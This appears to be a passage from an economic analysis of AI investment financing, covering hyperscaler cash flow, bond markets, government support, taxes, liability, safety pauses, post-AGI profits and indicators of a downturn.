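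The AI industry still seems far from funding its own growth. The largest spenders' operating cash barely covers their capital spending, and much of that cash comes from advertising, shopping and older software. They also borrow from pension funds and insurers, which hold workers' savings. OpenAI is even further from funding itself. *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026) reports that Microsoft took in $10 billion from OpenAI in the September quarter. That is about as much as OpenAI earned from all its customers, so investors had to cover nearly all its other costs.

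Edhan and Hellman's theory concerns whether enough savings exist, but owners with plenty of savings may still see nothing worth building. AI that speeds up AI research could make building more worthwhile, because the profits would arrive sooner. In the worked estimate, cutting the wait from ten years to five raised expected profit by about 60%. But a lab doing faster research would need more chips for its experiments, so it might spend more than it saved.

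### Governments as rivals and customers

The United States and China could each decide that losing a race to AGI would be worse than losing money on it. The American race to the Moon gives some idea of how much a government might spend for that reason. NASA's budget peaked in 1966 at about 0.7% of American GDP. The same share today would be roughly $230 billion a year, less than a third of what the hyperscalers expect to spend in 2026. That would support several labs, but it would not replace private investors. NASA's budget also fell for three years before the first Moon landing, so a government can cut its spending before a race is over, even if it is ahead.

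Rivalry sustains investment, but it can also lower the profit each company expects. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) reports that AI shares fell in July when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a cheaper model. Chinese companies are also becoming more cautious about spending. Alibaba has said it may lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide, and Tencent is considering how to get more from its AI spending in 2028.

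Government purchases are useful to a lab because an army keeps buying when share prices fall. But these purchases can end suddenly for political reasons, as Anthropic found when the American government labelled it a supply-chain risk.

A government can also support AI by guaranteeing loans. If CoreWeave borrowed $10 billion at 18%, it would pay $1.8 billion a year in interest. A guarantee that let it borrow at the government's rate would cut that to about $0.5 billion, but taxpayers would bear the loss if CoreWeave failed. In November 2025, OpenAI's Sarah Friar raised the possibility of a federal guarantee for loans to buy chips. After criticism, she said OpenAI was not asking for one.

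### Credit, power and permission to build

JPMorgan expects AI companies to sell $450 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026, and to raise about $95 billion more from riskier loans and asset-backed securities. It thinks debt markets are approaching their limit at that scale. It expects the industry to need $7 trillion by 2031, of which $2.9 trillion would have to come from shareholders, mostly from the hyperscalers' own cash. The remainder is about $4.1 trillion, or $820 billion a year. Public debt markets would provide about $545 billion in 2027, so banks, private lenders and landlords would have to provide the rest.

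Borrowing is also becoming more expensive. The Federal Reserve raised rates in 2026 for the first time since 2023, and yields on long-term government bonds reached levels last seen in 2002, according to Investing News Network. UBS estimates that neoclouds, the weakest borrowers, account for about 8% of capital spending on AI, while Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX account for 80%. If every neocloud stopped building, spending in 2026 would fall by about $80 billion. UBS therefore expects delays and takeovers among neoclouds, not a collapse.

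A credit squeeze takes time to affect construction because companies raise the money in advance. JPMorgan says that much of the construction planned for 2027 is already funded, and that money raised in 2027 will pay for construction in 2028.

#### Shortages delay spending more than they end it

Moody's expects data-centre capacity to keep growing in 2027, but American construction to be slower and more expensive than planned. Higher spending can't easily end the memory shortage, because three firms make all the world's high-bandwidth memory, the type AI chips use. Key4biz reports that some data-centre developers plan to generate their own power to avoid waiting years for a grid connection.

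A power shortage gives companies a reason to spread their orders over more years and stops them from overbuilding as fast as the telecom carriers did. But it is expensive for a company that gets its chips before its power. At the depreciation rate the Wachters assume, $10 billion of chips that wait a year for a grid connection lose $2.5 billion in value before they earn anything.

The midterm elections added to the delays. SemiAnalysis estimates that they have held up 5.8 gigawatts of American capacity due to open in late 2027 and early 2028. JPMorgan's forecast of 151 gigawatts for $7 trillion works out at about $46 billion a gigawatt, so the delay affects roughly $270 billion of investment. That is about 4% of the five-year total, and companies may build some of it later or in other countries. Tighter limits in many states at once would be more serious, because chipmakers would lose orders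 while existing data centres became more valuable.

### Taxes, liability and pauses

A tax on AI profits would directly reduce the expected reward for building AGI. If investors expected governments to take half of the profits in the worked estimate, on top of ordinary taxes, the expected profit would fall from about $1.4 trillion to $0.7 trillion. During the Second World War, the United States taxed profits it considered excessive at up to 95%. A tax that began only after AGI would discourage building less than one that began now, because investors discount distant taxes as heavily as distant profits.

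A company's liability for damage is limited in practice because it can't pay more than it has. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion a year. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so its shareholders face an expected loss of only $10 billion a year, and the other $90 billion falls on the public. A government could make the company account for more of the damage by requiring it to buy insurance, if any insurer would sell so much. A government could also limit liability further, as Congress did for nuclear power companies in 1957 because private firms would not build reactors without a limit.

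The cost of a safety pause depends on who joins it. If every lab delayed AGI by two years, the expected profit in the worked estimate would fall by about 17%, from $1.4 trillion to $1.15 trillion. A lab that paused alone could lose a much larger share of its expected profit. If it expected to win a fifth of the market, worth $280 billion, and half of its future customers moved to rivals while it waited, it would lose $140 billion. A joint pause would therefore cost each lab much less than pausing alone, but each would gain by continuing while the others stopped.

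Even if AI labs paused training together, Anthropic would still owe most of its computing payments, though it could use some of the capacity to serve customers. A pause would hurt chipmakers more, because labs that stopped training would need fewer new chips. When Dario Amodei called in September for AI development to slow and other industry leaders agreed, chip and AI shares fell around the world. Chip shares recovered within about a week, according to Investing News Network, so investors apparently didn't expect the calls for a slowdown to reduce orders for long.

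### Cheaper computing and disappointing models

Efficiency gains can reduce spending even if AI becomes more useful. In March, Google researchers released TurboQuant, a way to run AI models with far less memory, and shares in memory-chip makers fell. One analyst told Investing News Network that lower costs might increase demand in the long run. The effect on revenue depends on how much more people use AI. If the price halves, use has to double to keep revenue the same, and a 60% rise in use would leave revenue 20% lower.

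The SemiAnalysis forecast assumes much of this. It cut its estimate of chip spending in 2030 by 40% but its estimate of total processor area by only 15%, so buyers would pay about 29% less per unit of area than it had expected. Nvidia would earn less, while the AI labs would get cheaper computing, which Anthropic needs to widen its margins. But competition could force the labs to pass the saving on to customers, as happened with electricity.

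AI labs need their models to keep improving. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September and then stalled with GPT-6.2, so its revenue seems to depend heavily on having a model that customers prefer. If the best models stopped improving, rivals would catch up and prices would fall towards the cost of running the models. The labs could save money by training less, and might even report higher profits for a year or two, but they would have trouble persuading investors that much larger profits lay ahead.

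### If a company does build AGI

A company that built AGI might not keep the profits for long. The worked estimate of $12 trillion for the AI business when AGI arrives assumes that its profits would last forever. If rivals caught up after three years and competed the profit away, the business would be worth only about $1.6 trillion. With a ten-year lead, it would be worth $4.5 trillion. Most of the value therefore comes from profits after the first decade, when patents would have started to expire and competitors would have had their own AGI to help them catch up.

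Governments would also have a strong reason to tax the profits. They now raise much of their revenue by taxing wages, and Edhan and Hellman find that total wages can shrink as automation nears completion, even if the remaining workers earn at least as much as before. A government that wanted to keep paying pensions would have to tax the owners of AI instead. It could also limit the profits by regulating prices, as state commissions did with electricity. If a regulator allowed AI companies a 10% return on $1 trillion of investment, they would earn $100 billion a year instead of the $600 billion in the worked estimate.

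Public ownership could take even more of investors' profit, depending on what the state paid. A government that bought the companies at their market price would give investors their profit early. If it repaid only what they had spent, they would earn nothing for their risk, and investors who expected that would not have funded AGI. Money may also work differently after AGI. OpenAI warned its early investors that it might be hard to know what role money would play.

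These prospects should make AGI less attractive to build, but they probably have little effect on the people building it now. Staff can sell their shares long before anyone builds AGI, and investors can sell to others who expect to sell in time. Founders who keep their shares for years have more to lose from a later tax or takeover. Some may continue anyway, because they want to influence how AGI turns out or believe someone worse would build it first.

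### Which signs to watch

UBS would expect a lasting downturn in AI investment if the labs' revenue slowed meaningfully, if cloud customers used less of the available capacity, or if lower prices did not increase use enough. It would also reconsider its forecasts if larger investments stopped producing better models or if tighter financing held back the hyperscalers. The table shows the latest readings.

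| Sign | Latest reading | What a worse reading would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| AI labs' revenue | Anthropic's run rate rose $10 billion in October; OpenAI's was flat from September to November | Less profit on offer |
| Cloud sales | Grew 103% at Google, 62% at Oracle and 48% at Microsoft's Azure in the third quarter, faster than in the second | Less profit on offer |
| Capacity for rent | Almost sold out in mid-November | Less profit on offer |
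| New models | Customers were less impressed by GPT-6.2 than by GPT-6 | Less profit on offer |
| Free cash flow | Negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the third quarter | Less money to invest |
| Borrowing costs | Almost 18% on CoreWeave's bonds in late November | Less money to invest |
| Construction | 5.8 gigawatts of American capacity delayed | Later spending, and fewer chip orders |

Cloud sales are growing while weaker borrowers struggle to raise money, so conditions so far look more like 1873 than 1846. Chip rental prices should help distinguish the two. They would stay high if lenders withdrew while customers still wanted AI, because less new capacity would open, but they would fall if customers wanted less, even with easy credit.

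Full data centres do not prove that demand for computing power will last. Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, reports that companies renting out chips have customers lined up for years, while analysts are lowering their forecasts of AI spending. Many of those customers are AI labs and start-ups that pay with investors' money. If investors stopped funding them, they would stop renting, and the lack of funding would appear as a fall in demand.

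Anthropic's fourth-quarter results should help explain OpenAI's stalled revenue. If Anthropic's revenue also stalled in November and December, businesses are buying less AI than either company planned for.
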